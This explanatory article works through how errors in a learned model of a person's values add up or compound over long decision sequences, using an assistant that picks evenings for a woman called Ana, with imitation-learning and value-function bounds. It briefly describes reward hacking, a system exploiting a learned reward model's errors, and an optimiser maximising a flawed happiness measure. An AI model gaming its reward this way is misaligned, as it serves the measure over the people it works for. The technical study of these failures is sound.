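# How errors in a learned model of a person's values build up over long sequences of decisions

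## What is a learned value model, and what would it mean for its errors to compound?

A learned value model is a function that scores situations or actions by how good they are for a particular person. Engineers fit it to evidence about her, such as her choices, ratings or facial expressions. Much of the literature calls it a reward model or a preference model. An artificial agent can use the scores to decide what to do on her behalf, hundreds or thousands of times in a row. No fit is perfect, so some of the scores will be a little wrong. Over a long sequence of decisions, the errors might cancel out or add up at a steady rate. They might also compound, with earlier errors making later ones worse, so that the total damage grows faster than the number of decisions.

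Roboticists first met the problem in imitation learning, where a machine learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, started from the observation that a copy's mistakes change what it sees next, and trained programs to steer a car in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros. The value model comes from reward learning, which includes inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers from a person's behaviour what she seems to be maximising, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits scores to people's judgements and trains a system to earn high ones. The idea of using such learning to promote happiness goes back at least to Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, who wanted machines to learn to recognise happiness in faces,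 voices and body language, and to adopt what they learned as their innate values. In the same column he warned against reducing those values to one number such as average happiness, since the deaths of unhappy people would raise the average. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked whether a powerful machine of this kind would fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Re*, a mailing-list reply, answered that a recogniser good enough for a superintelligence would not mistake such pictures for happy people, and that he had since moved to recognition that keeps on learning. They were disagreeing about what researchers now call a Goodhart effect, the weakening or reversal of the link between a measure and its target when an agent optimises the measure.

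### Ana's year

Suppose a software assistant chooses an activity for a woman called Ana every evening for a year. The options include choir practice, the cinema, a walk, dinner with friends and a night in. For sixty evenings beforehand, a camera recorded Ana's facial expressions and she rated each evening herself. The developers used both to fit a function r̂ (read "r-hat") that scores any activity, on any kind of evening, from 0 to 1. The situation s is the circumstances of the evening, such as the weather and how tired Ana is, and the action a is the chosen activity. For example, r̂(s, a) might be 0.72 for a walk on a dry Tuesday after a good night's sleep.

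The true value r(s, a) is the score that r̂ should reproduce. It cannot be measured directly, but it can be thought of as the rating Ana would give with a clear head and full knowledge of how the evening went. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that a person's values in general fit any such function. People leave some pairs of goods unranked, construct many preferences on the spot from reasons, and care about how events fit together over time, which a score for one moment at a time cannot express. They would limit reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. Ana's evenings come fairly close to such a task, though even there choir practice and a visit to a sick parent may not be comparable on one scale. Studying how errors grow still requires assuming that r exists, because the errors in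 r̂ are its differences from r.

Facial expressions are a poor measure of what a person values. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on its earnings, so the researchers had a true score to fit against. Six of the paper's authors first tried to rank the three kinds of event from the recorded reactions, without being told which was which. Their rankings' agreement with the true order averaged 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only one of the six reliably beat chance after a correction for multiple tests. The researchers note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and that people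 often react late or in anticipation. Even so, the network they then trained could use live reactions to improve the taxi's behaviour. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly reports, from recorded training sessions, that learning from feedback predicted from expressions alone looked possible but left much room for improvement.

More recent work replaces the camera with a simulation. *RLVER* (2025) gives a simulated user an emotion score from 0 to 100, updates it after each of a chatbot's replies, and uses the score at the end of the conversation as the final reward. The researchers chose this design to avoid reward hacking, in which a system in training exploits the errors of a learned reward model. This removes one source of error, but the simulated user's emotions may differ from a real person's, and Ana's assistant, which serves a real person, still faces that problem.

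### Tonight's score and the rest of the year

A policy, written π, is the rule the assistant uses to choose an activity in each situation. The simplest policy picks the activity with the highest score tonight. The horizon T is the number of decisions in the sequence, 365 in Ana's case.

Evenings affect one another, so the best choice depends on more than tonight's score. Suppose a late concert on Thursday is truly worth 0.9 to Ana but tires her out, so that Friday and Saturday are worth only 0.4 each. If she had a quiet Thursday instead, all three evenings would be worth 0.7. The concert gives her a better Thursday but a lower total over the three evenings, 1.7 rather than 2.1. An assistant that considered only Thursday would still choose the concert, even with a flawless value model. The long-run value of a situation is the total true value Ana can expect from that point on. Reinforcement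 learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to maximise a total of scores, calls this the value function. It is different from the value model, which scores a single evening.

The sixty evenings on which the developers fitted r̂ also differ from the evenings on which the assistant uses it, a difference called a distribution shift. Some shifts happen whatever the assistant does, as when the sixty evenings were in winter and the assistant uses r̂ in July. The assistant causes others. If r̂ overrates parties, the assistant sends Ana to many of them, and by March she is short of sleep and surrounded by new acquaintances. That situation never occurred in the data, so r̂ can only extrapolate. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the same loop in imitation learning, where small early deviations from the expert lead the learner into situations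 where it imitates less accurately.

### Score error, forecast error and regret

When people say that a value model's errors grow, they may have any of several quantities in mind, and these can move independently. Write π̂ for the assistant's policy and π* for the best available one. Let J(π) be the total true value that a policy can expect over the year, and Ĵ(π) the same total reckoned with r̂ in place of r. Then:

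- score error, or per-decision error = r̂(s, a) − r(s, a), for one evening;
- forecast error = Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂), for the year;
- regret = J(π*) − J(π̂), for the year.

Regret in this sense is a calculated quantity and doesn't depend on how Ana feels about her choices. The baseline also varies between fields. Foster and colleagues, like most imitation-learning theorists, measure regret against the expert, who isn't necessarily the best available.

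Suppose r̂ is 0.05 too high for every activity on every evening. Over the year, the forecast is 18.25 too high (0.05 × 365). Regret is zero, because the error raises every score equally and so doesn't change the assistant's choices.

Suppose that r̂ gives the cinema its true score of 0.60 but gives choir practice 0.50, when it is really worth 0.80 to Ana. Suppose also that she doesn't get bored and that one evening has no effect on the next. The assistant sends her to the cinema every night and forecasts a total of 219, which is what she gets. The forecast error is zero, but the regret is 73, a quarter of the 292 she could have had from choir practice. Comparing the forecasts with Ana's evenings would not reveal the mistake, because r̂ is wrong only about an activity she never gets to do.

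Researchers who train language models face the same gap between score error and regret. They often grade a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two answers correctly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that accuracy tracks the regret of the resulting policy, but the link can weaken when the test prompts differ from the prompts in use. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), accuracy alone did not reliably predict how much the true reward rose in training. Combining accuracy with the spread of the scores over the policy's own answers worked better. Reward models that were accurate on other systems' answers but inaccurate on the policy's own trained the policy poorly. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench2, correlated negatively with the gain in true reward and was a far worse guide than accuracy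 on prompts from the training set. The "true" reward in those experiments is the output of another model, so the regret can be computed. There is no such stand-in for Ana. The average score error over her sixty recorded evenings is therefore a rather poor guide to her regret, which depends on how r̂ ranks the options in the situations the assistant brings about.

### How a total can grow with the horizon

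Even if the individual errors stay the same size, their sum can grow as the sequence gets longer. If r̂ is too high on some evenings and too low on others, without any pattern, the errors largely offset each other. The typical size of their sum then grows in proportion to the square root of T, so it doubles when there are four times as many evenings. If r̂ errs in the same direction every evening, the sum grows in proportion to T.

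Growth like T² requires choices on one evening to affect later evenings. Suppose one bad choice spoils every evening after it, perhaps because Ana falls out with the friends she would have spent them with. A longer sequence then has more chances for a bad choice and more evenings for each one to spoil, so doubling T quadruples the expected loss, as long as bad choices are rare. This is the pattern in the best-known theorem of imitation learning. Growth is exponential when each error makes the next one larger by a fixed percentage, so that every added evening multiplies the total by the same factor.

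The table gives the multiplier for each pattern, with an exponential rate of 1% an evening.

| Growth with T | 30 evenings | 365 evenings | 730 evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of T | 5.5 | 19 | 27 |
| In proportion to T | 30 | 365 | 730 |
| T squared | 900 | 133,225 | 532,900 |
| Exponential, 1% an evening | 1.3 | 38 | 1,428 |

An exponential with a low rate looks harmless for a long time. Here it is far below the straight line after one year and well above it after two. The steep patterns also reach a limit. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so Ana cannot lose more than 365 in a year, and even a hundredth of 133,225 is more than that. T² and exponential growth describe how fast the loss approaches that limit.

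In the strict sense, errors compound when their total grows faster than in proportion to T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses "error compounding" for the appearance of the squared horizon in the bound on the learner's loss. Proportional growth is a sensible threshold because T unrelated decisions, each with the same expected loss, would produce it. Faster growth means that earlier decisions are making later ones worse. As the assistant stays in charge for more evenings, the average loss per evening falls under square-root growth, stays the same under proportional growth, and rises when errors compound.

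Even specialists use the word more loosely than that. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes the compounding error problem as small errors that "may add together over time" until the learner strays far off course, typically by a factor that depends on the horizon, T. A factor of T, which is only linear growth, would fit that description. In everyday speech, people borrow the word from compound interest, which grows exponentially, and apply it to any total that has become large. The assistant whose scores are all 0.05 too high builds up a forecast error of 18.25 by the end of the year, but that error doesn't compound in the strict sense because it grows by the same 0.05 each day.

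Which pattern holds depends on the setting, even within imitation learning. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the error can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, and the learner is a smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from demonstrations. This can happen even in systems that naturally damp disturbances. With discrete actions, they note, earlier theory gives at most polynomial growth, such as T². Foster and colleagues prove that a learner can keep its regret proportional to the horizon, rather than to its square, if it copies a deterministic expert, uses one policy for all steps and trains on a suitable loss function. Ana's assistant chooses from a list, so its actions are discrete, but it has no expert to copy and picks whatever r̂ scores highest.

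## Do errors in a model of someone's feelings cancel out or add up?

Errors in r̂ can cancel out over a year only if they change direction from one evening to the next, and even then they cancel in the forecast but not in the regret. The source of the errors therefore matters. Ana's assistant has two kinds of evidence about her, the expressions the camera recorded and the ratings she gave afterwards, and each is subject to different errors.

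### Sources of error in emotional reactions

The software can misread Ana's face. It may take a yawn for boredom when she is tired, or think she is smiling at the film when she is smiling at a text message. Most of these mistakes have no consistent direction, but some do. If Ana smiles politely at dinner guests whether or not she enjoys their company, the software will overrate every dinner.

Even a correctly recognised emotion is only loosely tied to how good the evening was. According to appraisal theories in psychology, emotions arise from how people judge events against their desires and beliefs. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) modelled how observers predict the feelings of game-show contestants who secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. The contestants' interest in the money was not enough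 to explain the predictions, so the model also had to infer what each player believed and how much they cared about fairness and their reputation. The researchers also describe an earlier lottery study, in which a model matched observers' predictions of eight emotions well using the amount won, the gap between that amount and the expected one, and the absolute size of the gap. Two of these three inputs depended on what the winner had expected. This work concerns what observers think other people feel, and Houlihan and colleagues did not test whether the observers were right.

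If real feelings work in a similar way, expectations will distort r̂. Suppose, as an extreme case, that Ana's face showed only how much better or worse the evening was than she expected. After a few months she knows what to expect of choir practice (worth 0.80 to her) and the cinema (0.60). Her surprise at each would then average zero, and the assistant would have no reason to prefer either. Her actual reactions presumably reflect both enjoyment and surprise, so the measured gap between familiar activities would shrink but not vanish.

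Ana's own ratings avoid the problem of reading faces, but she makes them after the evening is over. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, showed that memory can mislead people about an experience they have just had. In a short trial, each of 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the researchers gradually warmed the water to 15 °C, which most students still found unpleasant. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, yet 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose it when asked which they would rather repeat.

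The students also turned a dial to report their discomfort from 0 to 14 as they felt it. Their discomfort was about 8.4 after the first minute of both trials and fell by an average of 2.65 during the extra half-minute. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, whereas the other 11 students split almost evenly. A second group of 37 students did the trials without the dial, and 24 of them chose the long one. The students' judgments of which trial had lasted longer were correct on average but had little to do with their choice.

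Kahneman and colleagues explain the result by a peak-and-end pattern: people judge an episode roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its last one, and largely neglect how long it lasted. They report the same pattern in people's ratings of short films, some pleasant, and in patients' ratings of colonoscopies that took from 4 to 69 minutes. Doctors and nurses who independently rated the patients' discomfort showed it too. So asking Ana's friends to check her ratings might not help, because they may well make the same mistake.

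A four-hour evening shows how this could affect r̂. A party gives Ana 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.7 in successive hours, an average of 0.55. A walk followed by supper gives her 0.6 every hour. The average of peak and end is 0.8 for the party and 0.6 for the walk and supper, so a value model fitted to her memories would rank the party higher. If every hour counts equally towards the true value, she loses 0.05 each time she goes to the party, or 18.25 if she goes every evening for a year.

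Whether every hour *should* count equally is debatable. Kahneman and colleagues regard their students' choice as a mistake. They found no advantage in the students' comments that made the extra pain worthwhile, and they doubted that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to stay in the water. An evening with friends is different, because a good memory may be worth having for its own sake. Some of the apparent bias in Ana's ratings could then be part of r.

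Momentary, remembered and predicted happiness often differ, according to one participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about whether errors in human feedback are dangerous. At a theme park, he says, he spends 95% of the day in queues, but they make up only about 30% of his memory of it.

Anticipation causes a further difficulty. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, suggests that pleasant and unpleasant feelings partly encode the brain's own estimate of long-run value, so a situation can feel good because good things tend to follow it. He gives the example of people who fear snakes, turn down trips to the zoo, and eventually become anxious about any situation where someone might invite them to one. The fear spreads back from the event to whatever leads up to it, much as a reinforcement-learning agent passes value estimates back to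 earlier situations. Sotala calls his focus on these feelings a preliminary conjecture, and notes that people can want things without liking them, which suggests that feelings don't encode all of the brain's estimate.

An assistant that takes such feelings for tonight's enjoyment will count some pleasures twice. Suppose Ana can afford one outing a week, either a concert on Monday or a dinner on Sunday. The concert is truly worth 0.9 more than a night in, and the dinner 0.6 more. When she has a dinner to look forward to, however, her face also scores 0.1 higher on each of the six evenings before it. The assistant adds 0.6 for the dinner to 0.6 for the waiting, gets 1.2, and books the dinner. If her face merely registered good news, she has lost 0.3 that week. If she really did enjoy looking forward to it, the extra 0.6 belongs in r and the assistant chose correctly. Her expression alone doesn't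 settle which. (Learning from people's preferences can likewise mistake means for ends, as a theorem discussed later shows.)

An error is random if it averages to zero over many repetitions of the same activity, and systematic if it tends to fall in the same direction. Every source above can produce both kinds.

| Source | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Misread expressions | A yawn, poor light, a smile at a text message | Polite smiles at every dinner |
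| Expectations | An unusually good or bad film | A shrunken gap between familiar activities |
| Memory | Ana's mood when she fills in the rating | Extra weight on peaks and endings |
| Anticipation | Whatever happens to be in her diary | Credit for anything that leads to enjoyment |

### Hibbard's proposal and the objection to it

The distinction helps make sense of the exchange between Hibbard and Yudkowsky. Hibbard's machines would value the happiness they recognised in people and learn to predict it, much as investors use learning programs to predict securities prices.

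Hibbard answered the objection about tiny smiling faces by saying he expected the errors to shrink as recognition improved, until it was better than any human's. Neural networks have since become much better at learning loosely defined concepts from examples than many people in the 2000s expected, which counts in his favour.

Yudkowsky argues that even a perfect recogniser of happiness would be a systematically wrong model of human values, because they are far more complicated than happiness. Many different functions also fit any finite set of examples but disagree elsewhere, and a powerful optimiser will look for whatever scores highest under the one it has. Greater intelligence would not correct this, because a machine could fully understand what its designers meant and still maximise the function they gave it.

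Hibbard's other reply was that recognition could keep learning. Whether that would help depends on what it learns from. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses a later version of Yudkowsky's argument, in which human raters make regular, predictable errors. The model that best predicts their ratings must then reproduce those errors. If Ana always overrates evenings that end well, a model that overrates them too will pass every test against her ratings. More training brings r̂ closer to her reports, so r̂ will pick up any consistent bias in them.

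### Why random errors still cost something

Suppose two activities are truly worth 0.60 and 0.50 to Ana, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.14, drawn afresh every evening. Consider first a programme of evenings that somebody fixed in advance. Over the year its errors largely offset each other, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 2.7 (0.14 × √365). If the programme consists of the better activity every night, its true total is 219, so the forecast will typically be within a percent or two. (An assistant that picks the higher score each night will also tend to pick overrated evenings, which pushes its forecast up, but that is a matter for a later section.)

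Regret, by contrast, adds up, because Ana loses 0.1 every evening the assistant picks the worse activity. This happens when the noise on the difference between the scores outweighs the true difference. If the two errors are independent, that noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, while the true difference is only 0.1. Under a normal distribution, the assistant therefore picks the worse activity with probability Φ(−0.1/0.2) = Φ(−0.5), or 31%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Over the year Ana loses about 11 points (365 × 0.31 × 0.1).

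Other evenings can't offset these losses. When the errors leave the ranking intact, Ana gets the better activity, which is the most she could have had anyway. Her regret on any evening is therefore 0 or 0.1, never negative. Over T evenings, the sum of the errors grows with the square root of T, but total regret grows in proportion to T.

A smaller error can do more harm if it is systematic. Suppose the assistant always scores the worse activity 0.15 too high relative to the better one, with no noise. It then picks the worse one every evening, and Ana loses 36.5. That is more than three times her loss in the noisy case, although 0.15 is less than the typical size of the noise. Both losses grow in proportion to the number of evenings, so neither compounds in the strict sense.

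The loss from random error is also limited. The assistant often picks the wrong activity when two are nearly equally good, but Ana loses little each time. A larger gap between them means a larger loss per mistake, but also fewer mistakes. With the same noise, Ana loses about 1.8 points a year when the gap is 0.01 and about 1.1 when it is 0.5. The most she can lose with two activities is roughly 12.4 points a year, when the gap is about 0.15.

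All these figures assume that the noise changes every evening, but much of the noise in Ana's ratings does not. The developers fit r̂ once, on sixty evenings. If Ana happened to be in a bad mood at a few choir practices during those weeks, the random errors in the data become a fixed error in the model, and the assistant repeats it all year. Suppose the noise on the difference still has a standard deviation of 0.2, but a single draw decides the ranking for all 365 evenings. The *expected* regret is still about 11, but Ana will lose either nothing, with a probability of 69%, or the full 36.5, with a probability of 31%, as she would from a systematic error.

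### What more observations can remove

Averaging repeated observations reduces random error because the errors partly cancel. If the assistant averages n independent observations of each activity before ranking them, the standard deviation of the noise on the difference falls from 0.2 to 0.2/√n. The table shows how the chance of choosing the worse activity and the expected regret over a year change with n. The last two columns add the bias of 0.15 in favour of the worse activity.

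| Observations of each activity | Worse one chosen, noise only | Expected regret | Worse one chosen, noise and bias | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 11.3 | 60% | 21.9 |
| 4 | 16% | 5.8 | 69% | 25.2 |
| 16 | 2% | 0.8 | 84% | 30.7 |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 0.0 | 99% | 36.3 |

When the scores are biased, more data makes the assistant choose the worse activity more often. The biased scores put that activity ahead by 0.05. After a single observation, noise outweighs this false lead 40% of the time, and the assistant picks the better activity by accident. After a hundred observations, the noise has mostly averaged out, and the assistant picks the worse activity almost every evening.

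Sixty evenings divided equally among five activities give twelve observations of each. If noise is the only source of error, that is enough to cut the expected regret to about 1.5, provided the twelve evenings are comparable. If a walk in the rain and a walk in the sun are worth quite different amounts to Ana, the assistant has to estimate them separately, and it may have only three or four observations of each.

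The errors must also be independent of one another to cancel out. Suppose Ana had a cold on most of her choir nights and was well whenever she went to the cinema. The observations of choir practice then share an error that averaging cannot remove. If this shared error accounts for a quarter of the variance of the noise on the difference between the two activities, the standard deviation of the estimated difference never falls below 0.1, however many evenings the developers record. The assistant therefore always has at least a 16% chance of choosing the worse activity.

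Finally, the assistant has to keep observing both activities. If an early error leads it to drop choir practice, as in the earlier example where it sent Ana to the cinema every night, it will improve only its estimate of the cinema, however many more evenings it observes.

### A bound for errors in the scores

The examples so far involve two activities and evenings that don't affect one another. A simple argument covers any number of activities and any way in which one evening affects the next. Suppose that every score is within ε of the truth, so that r̂(s, a) and r(s, a) never differ by more than ε in any situation or for any action. Suppose too that the assistant's policy π̂ earns the highest total that any policy can earn under r̂. As before, J is the true total over T evenings, Ĵ is the total reckoned with r̂, and π* is the best available policy. Then:

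1. J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + εT, because r̂ underrates each of the T evenings by at most ε.
2. Ĵ(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π̂), because no policy has a higher total under r̂ than π̂.
3. Ĵ(π̂) ≤ J(π̂) + εT, because r̂ overrates each evening by at most ε.

Combining the three lines gives J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2εT. The regret is at most twice the largest score error times the number of decisions.

If ε is 0.05, Ana can lose at most 36.5 in a year. She loses exactly that much if r̂ scores both a walk truly worth 0.60 and a film truly worth 0.50 at 0.55, and the assistant breaks the tie in favour of the film every evening. She then loses 0.1 each time. The factor of 2 is therefore the best possible without further assumptions, although the regret will often be much lower. For example, when r̂ is 0.05 too high for everything, the bound is still 36.5 but the regret is zero.

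Under these conditions, errors in the value model add up rather than compound, even when a choice on Monday changes what is possible on Friday. But the conditions are strong, since the assistant must maximise the total for the year. An assistant that maximises only tonight's score can have a perfect r̂ and still book the tiring concert from the earlier example, which lowered Ana's total over three evenings by 0.4.

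The assistant must also know how its choices affect later evenings. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies agents that have to learn this as well, in settings such as networks of interdependent software tools. One term in the paper's bound on regret approaches 2ε times the horizon when later steps count almost as much as earlier ones, as in the argument above. Another term, for errors in predicting the next situation, can grow faster than linearly with the horizon.

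The most demanding condition is that the error must be at most ε in every situation. An average error of 0.05 over the sixty recorded evenings doesn't guarantee that the error is that small everywhere. Suppose r̂ is almost perfect except for one kind of party that never occurred in the data, which it scores 0.5 too high. Then ε is 0.5 and the bound is 365, which is useless because Ana cannot lose more than that in a year.

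The two participants in the dialogue on human ratings disagreed about much the same point. One held that optimising an approximate value model does no harm if the model is approximately right everywhere. The other replied that he had once aimed to read as many pages a day as possible and had drifted towards lighter books, which looked to him like a failure of approximation. The bound suggests that both were right. Page count may be a tolerable measure of the value of the books he used to read, but it is a very bad one for light books. Its largest error was therefore big all along, although he didn't encounter it until he began to optimise.

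He also doubted that the model has to be right everywhere, since some situations hardly ever arise. The proof partly supports him. Line 1 uses the scores only for evenings that the best policy would bring about, and line 3 only for evenings that the assistant's own policy brings about. Even then, r̂ does damage only by underrating the best policy's evenings or overrating the assistant's. If it scores a dreadful party as even more dreadful, Ana loses nothing. But the developers can't check only the evenings that matter, because they don't know the best policy, and they don't know which evenings the assistant will bring about until they have fitted r̂ and let the assistant choose.

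### A bound for errors in long-run value

Planning a whole year exactly is usually impossible, because five activities give 5³⁶⁵ possible sequences of evenings, even before allowing for the weather. Many reinforcement-learning agents instead estimate the long-run value of each situation. To choose tonight's activity, such an agent adds each activity's score for tonight to the estimated long-run value of the situation that would follow, and picks the activity with the highest sum. An error in the estimated long-run value has different consequences from an error in a score.

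Theorists usually study endless sequences, and keep the totals finite by counting each step γ (gamma) times as much as the one before, where γ is slightly less than 1. Tomorrow evening counts γ times as much as tonight, and the evening after that counts γ² times as much. If γ is 0.99, a full point every evening forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, so the agent in effect looks about 100 evenings ahead.

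*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) tightened an earlier result by Dimitri Bertsekas. If the estimated long-run value of every situation is within ε of its true value under the best policy, then an agent that chooses as described loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy, from any starting situation.

The proof starts from the situation in which the agent loses most, where its loss is L. The agent picks the wrong action there only if it estimates that action to be at least as good as the right one. Its estimate of what follows the right action may be ε too low, and its estimate of what follows the wrong action ε too high. Since the agent weights both estimates by γ, the wrong action can be worse by up to 2γε, even if every later decision is perfect. Later decisions may also be wrong, so the agent may lose up to another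 L from the next evening onwards, which counts as γL tonight. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

At γ = 0.99 the factor 2γ/(1 − γ) equals 198, so an ε of 0.05 allows a loss of 9.9. One mistaken estimate can cause this whole loss because the agent acts on it again every evening. Suppose choir practice is truly worth 0.099 more to Ana than the cinema, and neither affects the next day. The assistant wrongly estimates that going to the cinema improves the long-run value of her future by 0.1. Discounted by γ, that is 0.099, which exactly offsets the cinema's lower value tonight. The assistant breaks the tie the wrong way and sends her to the cinema. It repeats the same estimate and choice every evening, and Ana loses 0.099 each time. Discounted by γ, her losses add up to 9.9.

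In this bound, ε is an error in a *total*, which runs from 0 to 100 when γ is 0.99, whereas in the 2εT bound it is an error in the score of a single evening, which runs from 0 to 1. An ε of 0.05 is therefore only 0.05% of the range here. If the estimates are off by 1% of the range, ε is 1 and the bound is 198, almost twice the largest possible loss.

Small errors can easily put the estimate of a total this far off. If each evening's score is 0.05 too high, the total is too high by up to 0.05/(1 − γ), which is 5. Putting that into Singh and Yee's bound gives 990. In general, a per-evening error of size e allows a loss of up to 2γe/(1 − γ)². The quantity 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon, and it appears twice because errors accumulate in the estimate of the total and the agent then acts on that estimate at every step. Singh and Yee also get a second factor of 1/(1 − γ) when they show how to bound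 ε in practice. Measuring ε directly requires knowing the true long-run values, but one can measure how much the estimates change when the agent recomputes them from one step ahead. If the largest such change is δ, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ).

This squared factor is a worst case for one way of making decisions. An assistant that planned exactly with the faulty scores and the same discounting would lose at most 2 × 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Its estimates of long-run value might be off by 5, but they would all follow from a single set of scores, so the argument behind the 2εT bound would apply. The larger loss can arise when an agent approximates the long-run values separately, with errors that favour the wrong action in one situation after another.

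Recent work on how much data an agent needs shows the effect of allowing for that worst case. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) considers agents that care about risk as well as the expected total, and that can draw samples from a simulator of their environment. It calculates how many samples are enough to estimate long-run values to within ε, and how many are enough to find a policy within ε of the best. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the second number is 4γ²/(1 − γ)² times the first. This is the square of Singh and Yee's factor, and it equals 39,204 at γ = 0.99. For agents that care only about the expected total, however, the paper cites earlier bounds that require the same order of samples for both tasks, at least when ε is within a limited range. Random sampling errors evidently need not combine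 in the most damaging way, but these results don't show the same for systematic errors like those in Ana's ratings.

A policy can fail badly even when its loss by this measure is small. Singh and Yee warn that if a task consists only of reaching a goal, and γ is low enough, a policy that never reaches the goal may score almost as well as one that does. Suppose Ana cares most this year about singing in a concert sixty evenings from now. With γ at 0.9, the concert counts for less than 0.2% of its value tonight, so an assistant could let her miss every rehearsal with almost no drop in its score. With γ at 0.99, the concert counts for 55%, but the bound on her loss is 11 times as large.

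The theorem also doesn't establish whether an agent can make ε small. Singh and Yee pointed out in 1994 that there were few guarantees of this when an agent approximates long-run values instead of storing a separate number for every situation. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) still lists the lack of general guarantees under approximation among the field's weaknesses, and adds that the algorithms can settle on a poor policy without any sign of it.

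## Why do small errors grow faster when they lead into unfamiliar situations?

The bound of 2εT holds only if the scores are accurate even in situations that nobody recorded. If a system's own mistakes lead it into such situations, it tends to make more mistakes there, and the damage can grow faster than linearly in T. Theorists first showed this for imitation learning, where the system copies an expert and has no value model.

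Suppose Ana's sister Marta used to choose Ana's activities, and the developers trained an assistant to copy Marta instead of fitting r̂. Using records of each evening's situation and Marta's choice, they fit a policy that predicts the choice from the situation, a method called behaviour cloning. This method treats each situation as if it were unrelated to the policy's previous choices. But if the policy sends Ana to four parties in a row, which Marta never did, the records don't show what Marta would have chosen on the fifth evening.

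### The T²ε theorem

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Let ε now stand for an error rate, the share of evenings on which the copy would choose differently from Marta in the situations that *Marta* brings about. An evening is worth between 0 and 1, as before. Over T evenings, Ana can then expect to lose at most T²ε compared with what Marta would have given her. The argument needs four steps:

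1. Until the copy makes its first mistake, it has done exactly what Marta would have done, so it faces the situations that she would have faced. Its error rate there averages ε.
2. The chance of at least one mistake in T evenings is at most the sum of the chances for the separate evenings, which is Tε.
3. After the first mistake, Ana may be in a situation that Marta's records don't cover, and nothing is known about how the copy behaves there. At worst she loses a full point every evening, or T in all.
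4. If the copy makes no mistake, she loses nothing. Her expected loss is therefore at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

With one mistake in a thousand evenings, the bound on Ana's loss is 0.9 points over a month and 133 over a year, more than a third of the 365 points she could have. If each mistake spoiled only its own evening, she would lose at most 0.365 points in the year. With one mistake in a hundred evenings, the bound for the year is 1,332 points, which is more than she has to lose.

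Ross and colleagues note that some problems reach this bound. They cite an example in which the learner does as badly as possible at every step with probability Tε, and otherwise does as well as the expert. That happens when all the mistakes come at the start, when each one can ruin the whole sequence. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the year, the first mistake would come later on average and the bound would be about half as large, but it would still grow with T².

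### A chain with two states

The theorem allows for the worst case after a mistake, but a simple model shows what happens in less extreme cases. Suppose the copy is always either inside the situations it knows or outside them. At each step inside, it has a 0.01 probability of making a mistake and leaving, and the step on which it leaves counts as outside. If it never returns, the probability that it is still inside after t steps is 0.99ᵗ. The expected number of steps outside is T minus the sum of these probabilities over all T steps. The table compares this case with two others, in which the copy has some chance of returning at each step.

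| Steps in total | Outside, if it never returns | Outside, if it returns with probability 0.01 | Outside, if it returns with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 37 | 29 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 476 | 90 |

If the copy never returns, doubling the sequence from 10 to 20 steps raises the expected number of steps outside from 0.53 to 1.97, almost fourfold. This T² pattern holds approximately for sequences well below 1/0.01 = 100 steps. Growth then slows because the steps outside can't outnumber the total steps. From 100 to 1,000 steps, the expected number grows by a factor of 24 rather than 100. On much longer sequences, growth is again nearly proportional to T, but each extra step adds almost a full step outside, compared with a hundredth at the start.

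The middle column reproduces an example from Kääriäinen (2006), whose formula Ross and colleagues quote. A program predicts each item in a sequence of two symbols from its own previous answer. If that answer was wrong, the next one will be wrong too, unless the program makes a second error that cancels the first. If its error rate is ε when the previous item is correct, it makes an expected T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2 mistakes over T predictions. Even when ε is only 1%, the program is wrong half the time in the long run.

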